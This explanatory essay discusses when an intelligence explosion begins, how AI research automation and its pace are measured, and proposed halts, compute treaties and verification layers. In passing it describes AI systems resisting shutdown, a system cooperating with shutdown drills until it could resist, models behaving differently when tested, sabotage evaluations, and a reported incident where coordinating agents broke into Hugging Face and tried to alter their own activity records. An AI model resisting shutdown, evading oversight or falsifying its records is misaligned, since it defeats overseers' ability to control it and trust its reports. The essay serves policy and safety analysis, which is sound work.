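Even an enormous lead does not guarantee domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and it also chose not to try. To dominate, a project with the best AI would likewise have to decide to try, and it would have to turn its lead into physical power against opponents who may have nuclear weapons.

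### Unstoppable by whom?

If the explosion begins when nobody can stop it, then no halt can work after it begins. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show how hard a halt would be now or how soon one will become impossible.

The answer also depends on who is trying to stop it. Consider another invented timeline:

| Who tries to stop AI development | Last date on which they can | What has changed after that |
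|---|---|---|
| The leading company | March, year 2 | Two rivals have systems just as good |
| The company's own government | October, year 3 | Another country makes its own chips and models |
| All major governments together | June, year 5 | AI systems run the power grids and armies, and resist shutdown |

In April of year 2, the head of the leading company could truthfully say that she can no longer stop AI, but a joint halt by governments would remain possible for more than three years after that. People inside AI companies who say "this can't be stopped" may therefore be right that they can't stop it themselves but wrong about what everyone could do together.

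The definition of irresistibility includes the word "feasible", and what is feasible depends on politics as well as technology. If everyone on Earth agreed to switch off the data centres tomorrow, they could do it, but nobody expects them to agree. So AI may become irresistible for political reasons long before it does for technical ones. But political change, for example after a frightening accident, might make a halt feasible next year even if it isn't this year.

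A coalition also needs time to act. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This might come years before AI takes over. In the invented timeline, suppose that governments need two years to negotiate a halt and put it into effect. They lose the power to stop AI in June of year 5, so the point of no return is June of year 3. In July of year 3 nothing would look different, and the governments would still be stronger than any machine, but they would be too late. If they had drafted the agreement and trained the inspectors beforehand, and so needed only six months, the point of no return would move to December of year 4, even if AI advanced at the same pace.

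It is also hard to know when the point has passed, because the only direct test is to try to stop. A company could switch off its most important system for a day as a drill, but success would show only that the system can be switched off for a day when the staff know it's coming back. If the drill failed, that would be good evidence of irresistibility, but it would come too late to be useful. A capable system with the goal of staying in operation might also cooperate with every drill until it could resist being shut down. People may therefore be able to date the loss of control only in hindsight, if at all.

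### Before the speed-up, during it or long after

How much a halt can still achieve depends on whether people lose control before, during, or long after a sharp speedup in AI progress.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI abilities and without any AI plotting to take power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence governments, which then make it easier to replace workers.

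Suppose a country gets 60% of its tax revenue from firms run largely by AI, and its hospitals and food supply depend on the same systems. Its parliament can still vote to switch them off, but doing so would bring bankruptcy and hunger. If every other country is in the same position, AI is irresistible in practice, even if it improves no faster than before.

In this case, a ban on training new models would not address the problem, because existing systems would keep running and people would keep depending on them. A halt would have to limit deployment, for example by keeping human staff who could take over essential services. A slowdown could also help by giving institutions time to adapt. Governments that waited for AI research to speed up sharply before acting would miss the event.

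It is unclear how likely this is. In wars and embargoes, societies have given up things they depended on, despite the great hardship this caused. People who still have votes might use them early enough to keep some control. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a way control could disappear, but nobody has watched it happen to a whole society, so how fast it would happen is a guess.

During an intelligence explosion, the time available for a halt is measured in months. Suppose that people lose control when progress reaches ten times today's pace, and that a coalition needs a year to impose a halt. On Chan and colleagues' figures, progress reaches that pace 17 months after full automation, so the coalition must begin within the first five months. If it waits until the pace has visibly doubled, it will have only seven and a half months left, which is too short to impose the halt.

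In this ordering, the main purpose of a slowdown is to make a halt possible. If governments could halve the speed of the whole process as soon as they saw the doubling, the seven and a half months would become 15, which is long enough to arrange the halt. This works only if governments can impose the slowdown much faster than the halt, so they would need to have the legal powers and technical means already.

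By this definition, the explosion might begin long after it had ended by most other definitions, or it might never begin. AI progress might speed up greatly, and machines might surpass people at most intellectual work, while people kept the ability to switch them off for decades. This could happen if several competing projects kept one another in check, as Hanson's view suggests, or if machines continued to need human labour.

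A halt would then remain possible for a long time, and people could learn from the first superhuman systems before deciding whether to stop. But even while people could still stop AI, a government could use an obedient system to oppress its citizens, or a criminal could use one to design a weapon. Stopping would also probably become harder each year as people relied more on AI, so a long wait could end in the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

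### When the chance to stop really ends

On this definition, the onset is the last moment when a named coalition could still have stopped the process or opposed its product. A claim about the onset has no definite date unless it names the coalition. To prevent the event, a halt must preserve the means of stopping, which include control over chips and electricity, people who can do essential work without AI, and a balance of power in which no single project can defy the rest. This may require limiting deployment as well as research. The coalition's time to act ends at the point of no return rather than at the onset, and its length depends partly on how much the coalition has prepared.

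A superintelligence that controls its own power supply and can outthink every government may well be impossible to stop. The most common mistake is to infer from this that nobody can stop one from being developed now. The power of a future superintelligence is no evidence for that claim, which is about companies, governments and the chips they use today. Anders Sandberg has warned that treating the singularity as destiny makes people feel helpless, and people who feel helpless are less likely to try to stop anything.

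Vinge believed both claims but argued for them separately. He based his claim about the present on competition between people, then qualified it by remarking that "we are the initiators". He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that people can still influence the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which push would help. Showing that AI can't be stopped now would require showing that the major governments could not agree on a halt, or could not enforce one for long enough to matter. How powerful the machines would be afterwards affects how much harm a failure to stop them would do, but it doesn't make that failure more certain.

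## Judging whether it has begun and how much time is left

You can check a claim that the intelligence explosion has begun, or that people still have time to stop it, in five steps:

1. Name the definition behind the claim.
2. Choose an indicator that fits the definition.
3. Set the line in advance, by writing down which reading would count as the onset.
4. Read the indicator, and find out who measured it and whether anyone else checked.
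5. Compare the time left with the time people need to act.

It matters to define an explosion before looking at the measurements, because someone who looks first can usually find a definition that fits what they see. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. By that estimate, an explosion may have started at Anthropic if the term means a doubled pace, but seems a long way off if it means a tenfold pace.

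### Choosing an indicator

To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues would track the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, to measure automation, and improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, to measure the pace of AI progress.

Automating research doesn't necessarily speed it up, though people often confuse the two. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same speed, automation would be complete and the pace wouldn't change. Partial automation also has a limited effect by itself. Suppose AI takes over 26% of researchers' working hours and does that work instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 74, so the company works only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still do.

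Alan Chan also co-wrote *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a longer list of 14 metrics, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company-level figures such as headcount and spending. The paper recommends using several together because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Most of the metrics fit some definitions of an explosion much better than others.

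If the event is the arrival of superhuman machines, the most suitable test is an experiment that gives the same research tasks to AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams. If AI alone beats the mixed teams, people no longer add anything on those tasks. But real research has vaguer goals than test tasks and can take months. Some test tasks come from public sources, so a model may have been trained on the answers. The result also depends on the AI's tools and the human participants' skill, and companies may leave out results that make their models look weak.

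Test scores also stop tracking progress once every new model scores close to 100%, because they can hardly rise whether progress is speeding up or has stalled. Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking skill. Measures of automation have the same limit. If AI already writes 98% of a company's code, that figure can hardly rise, even if the company's research becomes ten times as fast.

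To judge how close they are to fully automating research, companies could track how researchers spend their time, how much AI takes part in major decisions, and what AI systems may do without anyone's approval. They could also report the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to compute. But compute's share might rise only because chips became more expensive, and a fast-growing company might hire more researchers while automating most of what each of them used to do.

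The most direct metric on the list for detecting a sharp rise in pace is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. It measures how fast software is improving but can't establish that AI caused the improvement. Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to detect, because you also need to know how much each gain in capability adds to research. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, which would help to estimate that contribution. Ord's generation time is the quantity to watch for signs of unlimited growth in finite time.

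Tracking loss of control requires different indicators. A company can instruct an AI system to sabotage the company's research and measure how often its safeguards catch the attempt. It can also count the times its systems have tried to sabotage real work or hide what they did. The staged attempts don't show whether a system would sabotage research without being told to, and advanced models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

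Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing the people instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, any work that depended on that research would stop until they could. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more, so some teams might well fail. The audit gives a clear threshold, but it tests whether people understand a system, which may be neither enough nor necessary for them to be able to switch it off.

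### Much of the evidence is inside the companies

AI companies use their newest systems themselves before anyone else can. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI inside the company or don't specify which indicators to report. Some companies voluntarily publish figures, but they choose which figures to publish.

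In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from AI that does AI research. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey it relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk, and its argument didn't account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

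From 12 August to 29 October, METR had much deeper access. It saw scores for unreleased models and figures on computing, and interviewed about 15 staff. It also compared the public and private versions of an August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

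The acceleration is much harder to see without the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* From its public models alone, you could argue there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

METR's report didn't make all this evidence public. Anthropic could remove anything confidential, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who wants a slowdown, but the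 cuts also mean the public has to trust one organisation's reading of evidence that almost nobody else can see.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. A government could then judge whether an intelligence explosion had begun without publishing details that others could copy, but it would still need staff who could tell whether the figures were right.

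### Setting the line before the reading

Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI publish metrics on automated research but have proposed no values at which those metrics would trigger limits. Some researchers doubt that a good red line exists. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one complained, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For instance, a company might stay just under a red line for AI-written code while its research sped up in other ways. But a vague red line is worse in one respect, because people can move it once they know the result.

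Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. METR's estimate is so close to a doubling that whether the threshold has been met depends on details. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

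If the best estimate must reach 2, Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold. If the company must be confident that the true figure is at least 2, it is even further away. But if the rule is to act unless the company can rule out a doubling, it should act now. Any of these rules could be reasonable if Anthropic had chosen it beforehand, but choosing one today would in effect decide the result.

The word "sustained" is also open to interpretation, because the faster pace has lasted only about a year. Judging from METR's report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to the policy.

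Sceptics can also change their criteria after seeing the evidence. Someone might say they'll believe in an acceleration when benchmark scores show one, and then, when the scores do, object that benchmarks don't reflect real work. The objection may be correct, but it would be more convincing if they had raised it before seeing the scores.

### Readings of automation

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result, whether or not that person understands it. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. These are the company's own figures, and it notes that its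 own models made the ratings.

OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", based on its own measurements. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though the researchers may need hours or days.

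Both companies have therefore automated a substantial part of their research, but neither claims to have automated all of it. The figures don't show how much this has sped up their work.

### Readings of pace

On 5 November, METR published its overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it.

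If that guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the measured pace, and without AI the pace would be roughly 1.2 times the old one. If the definition counts only acceleration caused by AI, Anthropic is a little further from a doubling than it is by the headline figure.

Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

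METR also doubts its own measurement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rise look steeper by comparison. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, for example, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5.

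There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and computing credits. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. The estimates have also risen with newer models, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report.

The public Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show the same change. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, first estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year after April 2024. With data up to September 2026, it put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Both findings could be true, because Epoch tracks the best public model from any company. Anthropic's progress could speed up without changing the overall trend, especially if it didn't release its strongest models.

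Epoch's figures also show why faster progress alone is poor evidence of an explosion. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That is almost the same acceleration as METR found at Anthropic, but it began when AI was doing far less of the research. Someone who used a doubling of the pace as the threshold, regardless of its cause, might have declared an explosion two years too early.

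### Naam's case that no explosion shows in the data

In September 2026, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in his essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, summarises Naam's reasons in a Noahpinion post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should also speed up research by less than the last, and further acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

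METR's report, which appeared about two months later, is evidence against that last point, at least at one company, but it doesn't settle the others. A real acceleration can still run into diminishing returns, and METR had little confidence in its finding that no major bottleneck would appear within 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

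The size of the gap is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain is 9% per point and that 15% is required, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. If they are right, a modest improvement in how useful AI is to researchers could close the gap, whereas Naam's calculation implies that it would take a much bigger change. Both calculations use limited data, and Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

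Naam's second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete, based on METR's time horizon, with OpenAI's records of real work. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

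This is a strong objection to reading a benchmark curve as a forecast of what AI can do in an office or a laboratory. It is weaker against METR's finding about Anthropic, because Naam and METR are partly describing different work and different companies. METR limited its finding to well-specified tasks, and Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has released less detail than OpenAI.

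Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take a middle position. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but conclude that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from unreliable addition to major results in about three years. If he is right, the short tasks in today's records are a poor guide to next year's.

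### The definitions against the evidence

The table gives the position in early November 2026.

| Definition | Has the onset come? | Evidence | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes substantially to building AI | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code | Few dispute the fact; Cunningham and colleagues object that very broad definitions of self-improvement would cover almost any technology |
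| AI does all AI research | No | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work, with people supervising | Nobody cited here claims that it has; some extrapolate to late 2027, while Naam sees only short tasks automated |
| Machines surpass people at every intellectual task | No | GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that researchers can complete | People who count superhuman ability in a few fields, such as mathematics, as enough |
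| AI makes progress at least twice as fast | Possibly, at Anthropic | METR's estimate of 1.9 times, mostly due to AI | Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold; in September Naam saw no acceleration |
| AI compresses years of progress into months | No | Even the top of METR's interval, 2.8, is below Forethought's line of slightly over three | thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away |
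| Acceleration sustains itself without more people or chips | Probably not | Cunningham and colleagues find the loop too weak but strengthening | Naam thinks it is much further off; the threshold is so uncertain that others could argue it has passed |
| Capability grows without limit in finite time | No | Nobody has shown that generation times are shrinking towards zero | Hardly anyone, since few expect infinite capability |
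| No feasible group can stop the process | Not on present evidence | People still run the research at Anthropic, and AI still needs human labour | Vinge thought competition made the race unstoppable long ago |

The "possibly" for a doubled pace is the least well-supported answer in the table. It depends on one company, one index and evidence that outsiders can't inspect, and a second measurement could move it toward yes or no.

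The row on generation times also deserves caution. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Those dates are too vague to show whether the intervals are getting shorter. They also don't show whether each model helped build the next, and Ord counts a model as a new generation only if the previous one helped build it.

An incident in July 2026 is relevant to irresistibility. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board, and some of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. They escaped one company's control for a time, which is a warning about safeguards but much less than escaping the control of every government.

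### How much time is left

An estimate of the time left needs a starting point, an endpoint and a curve between them, and people often choose the curve without saying so. Anthropic's figures show Claude leading 1% of the work in March and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 100% in November 2027. This is close to the estimate of the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that something close to full automation is plausible by the end of 2027.

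But if the share had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 100% in October 2026. That month, METR learned from Anthropic that AI still mostly assisted researchers. The share could also level off at 60% because the remaining tasks are much harder. Even 100% wouldn't be full automation by this measure, since a person would still approve the work.

Whatever the estimate, someone has to compare it with how long a response would take. The delays in this example are invented:

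| Step | Starting from nothing | Terms and inspection prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the onset | 3 months | 3 months |
| Reach agreement | 12 months | 1 month |
| Enforce it | 6 months | 1 month |
| Total | 21 months | 5 months |

Suppose that governments have about 18 months, which is roughly how long it would take to get from full automation to a tenfold pace on Chan and colleagues' estimate. If they start from nothing when AI fully automates its own research, they finish three months too late. If they have prepared, they finish with 13 months to spare. Preparation saves 16 months in total, 11 on agreement and five on enforcement. Governments that had prepared only the enforcement would finish with just two months to spare.

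If we instead count from partial automation, for example when AI leads a quarter of the research, and this comes 12 months before full automation, governments have 30 months. Even those that start from nothing would finish nine months early.

That answer assumes that progress doesn't speed up until automation is complete, but METR's report suggests it may speed up sooner. By Chan and colleagues' figures, if the pace has already doubled when automation is complete, only about seven and a half months remain before it is tenfold.

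| When the clock starts | Time until a tenfold pace | Starting from nothing (21 months) | Prepared (5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 18 months | 3 months late | 13 months early |
| Partial automation, with no speed-up until full automation | 30 months | 9 months early | 25 months early |
| Partial automation, with a doubled pace by full automation | About 20 months | About 1 month late | About 15 months early |
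| Full automation, with the pace already doubled | About 8 months | About 13 months late | About 3 months early |

The example's most optimistic assumption may be that detection takes three months. METR took almost that long to study a single company that had invited it in. The acceleration it found began around October 2025, about 13 months before an independent assessment was published. If detection took 13 months, the prepared governments would need 15 months, which fits within the 18-month window but not the eight-month one. Governments that started from nothing would need 31 months, so even a 30-month window would be too short.

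Starting a halt at partial automation could give up useful progress for little benefit. If Naam is right about the feedback loop, AI might do a quarter or even half of all AI research for years without causing an explosion. Prepared governments can wait longer for better evidence. In the 18-month case, they could wait more than a year after full automation and still act in time, while unprepared governments would have to start three months before full automation.

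## Halting before it begins

Governments can save time by preparing for a halt, mostly by agreeing on its terms in advance. They have to decide what the halt would stop, which countries must join, what would trigger it and what would end it. Each choice suits some definitions of an intelligence explosion better than others, so a halt could work as planned and still fail to prevent the event people feared.

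### What to stop

| What the halt stops | Event it fits best | How that event could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | The arrival of superhuman machines, or the loss of control | Developers may not know what they have built until they finish |
| Training above a compute limit | An explosion driven by more and better chips | Better algorithms get more out of the runs that remain legal |
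| AI systems doing AI research | Full automation, or years of progress in months | A company keeps people in nominal charge |
| Research on better algorithms | A software-driven explosion | A small team works in secret |

None of these would do much about the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A ban on superintelligence is easy to explain but hard to apply, because nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four technical governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes a limit on training compute, which developers can calculate in advance. The researchers would prefer to limit what AI systems can do. They measure compute in FLOP, the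 number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A compute limit is well suited to halting a hardware-driven explosion, which needs more and more computing power. It becomes less effective over time if better software is enough, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP and a dangerous system needed 100 times as much today, developers could legally train that system after a little over four years at that rate. At the sixfold rate that Genewein and colleagues report for modern systems, they could do so after about two and a half years.

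Governments could keep lowering the compute limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. A single discovery could also use up the safety margin at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The limit would lose its effect more slowly if researchers can find such improvements only through very large experiments. Whether they need such experiments is the unsettled question in the dispute about compute bottlenecks.

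An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a moratorium based on a compute limit. Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research, although they think banning research is normally a bad idea.

### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would be free of oversight. The upper limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

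To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow.

The research restrictions would cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. The draft argues that governments could enforce the restrictions because few people have the necessary skills. It puts the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview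 these people, track where they work and be stationed in the riskiest organisations.

That argument has weakened since 2025. Anthropic now reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research work, and the draft would leave existing models running. If such models can replace scarce experts, a secret project needs fewer people, which leaves inspectors with fewer to question. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people use existing systems as well as how they train new ones. Their framework concentrates on training, so it depends on the halt starting before AI research is largely automated.

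They want nearly every country to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would initially form the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on any that refused.

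The halt in the draft agreement begins when the agreement takes effect, whatever AI can do at that point. Its designers chose this because they think nobody could recognise the right moment soon enough. This avoids the dispute about when an intelligence explosion begins, but governments must make large sacrifices before the danger is obvious. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

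The halt could last for decades. Ending it might require a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It might also require wide agreement that the alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Since changes need the council's consensus, either the United States or China could block an end to the halt.

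### Statements and laws against superintelligence

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Its conditions for lifting the ban, quoted by Scher and colleagues, are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the signatories included Nobel Prize winners and faith leaders.

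People who disagree about compute limits or treaties can all support such a short statement. But the conditions don't specify how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public support, or who decides. A government could claim that both conditions had been met if it wanted to continue, or could always find a scientist who disagreed if it wanted to stop for good.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), they define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The two parts of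 this definition correspond to the arrival of superhuman machines and the loss of control.

In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The halt would apply well before superintelligence.

Small differences in wording could change when the ban takes effect. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of the bill includes systems that *match* human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Lawyers could plausibly argue that some current models already qualify. If the ban instead covered only systems that *exceed* human ability across most domains, it might not apply for years.

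The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and by itself it would bind only the United States, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements. Sanders has separately urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty (Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*, 2026).

### Red lines and what AI researchers think of them

A red line is a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a major response from governments or developers. The best-known red line on self-improvement comes from an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, where participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This red line fits the definition based on full automation, and a company could evade it by having staff approve every change.

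In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers about red lines, and they published the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

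The researchers disagreed about red lines. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Bodkin and colleagues quote a complaint from these interviews that concrete red lines drift away from the real danger. Another participant said that a line drawn too early could block useful work, and one drawn too late would be useless. Others thought compliance would be extremely hard to verify, or that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

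Field and colleagues report in their abstract that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research companies have automated. In the main text, they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. Both can be true, because a participant may want reporting as well as fixed limits. Reports can't stop a company from exceeding a limit, but a limit on work inside the company is useless without them. Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to reserve AI that can do AI research for internal use, so outsiders might not see a company exceed the limit.

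The study covers the arguments well but doesn't reliably show how many researchers hold each view. Only 14% of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, classified the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also predated most of the evidence that Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

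Some participants wanted rules that could adapt as AI changes. Scher and colleagues try to allow for this by letting the head of their proposed technical body immediately change the compute limits and the boundaries of banned research in an emergency. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must establish both that every declared use of a large group of chips is what its owner claims and obeys the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. A violator will look for the easiest gap, so a perfect check on declared data centres achieves little if a country can hide another one.

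They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle be enough on its own, with the others as backup.

| Layer | How it works | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved system software and logs traces of its work | Current versions are probably hackable, and insecure chips may need replacing |
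| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The analysis is unsolved, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use or other physical signs, and a trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work | Inspectors still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
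| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose a company says it spent March answering customers' questions with an old model. Sensors show how much power its chips used. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, and calculate how much power all the declared work should have needed. If that is only 60% of the power the chips used, the rest may have gone to a secret training run.

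Companies and governments won't want inspectors to see their models or data. Confidential computing, a security feature in some AI chips, could let inspectors run an agreed test and receive only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get past current versions of the feature.

They think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Governments could probably still evade the three technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Scher and colleagues expect chip features that resist a hostile government to take two to five more years to develop. A halt that began next year would therefore depend mostly on inspectors at data centres, informants and spies.

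Several imperfect layers of verification can still be a strong deterrent. If each of three layers had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch it about 88% of the time. But they might not fail independently, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

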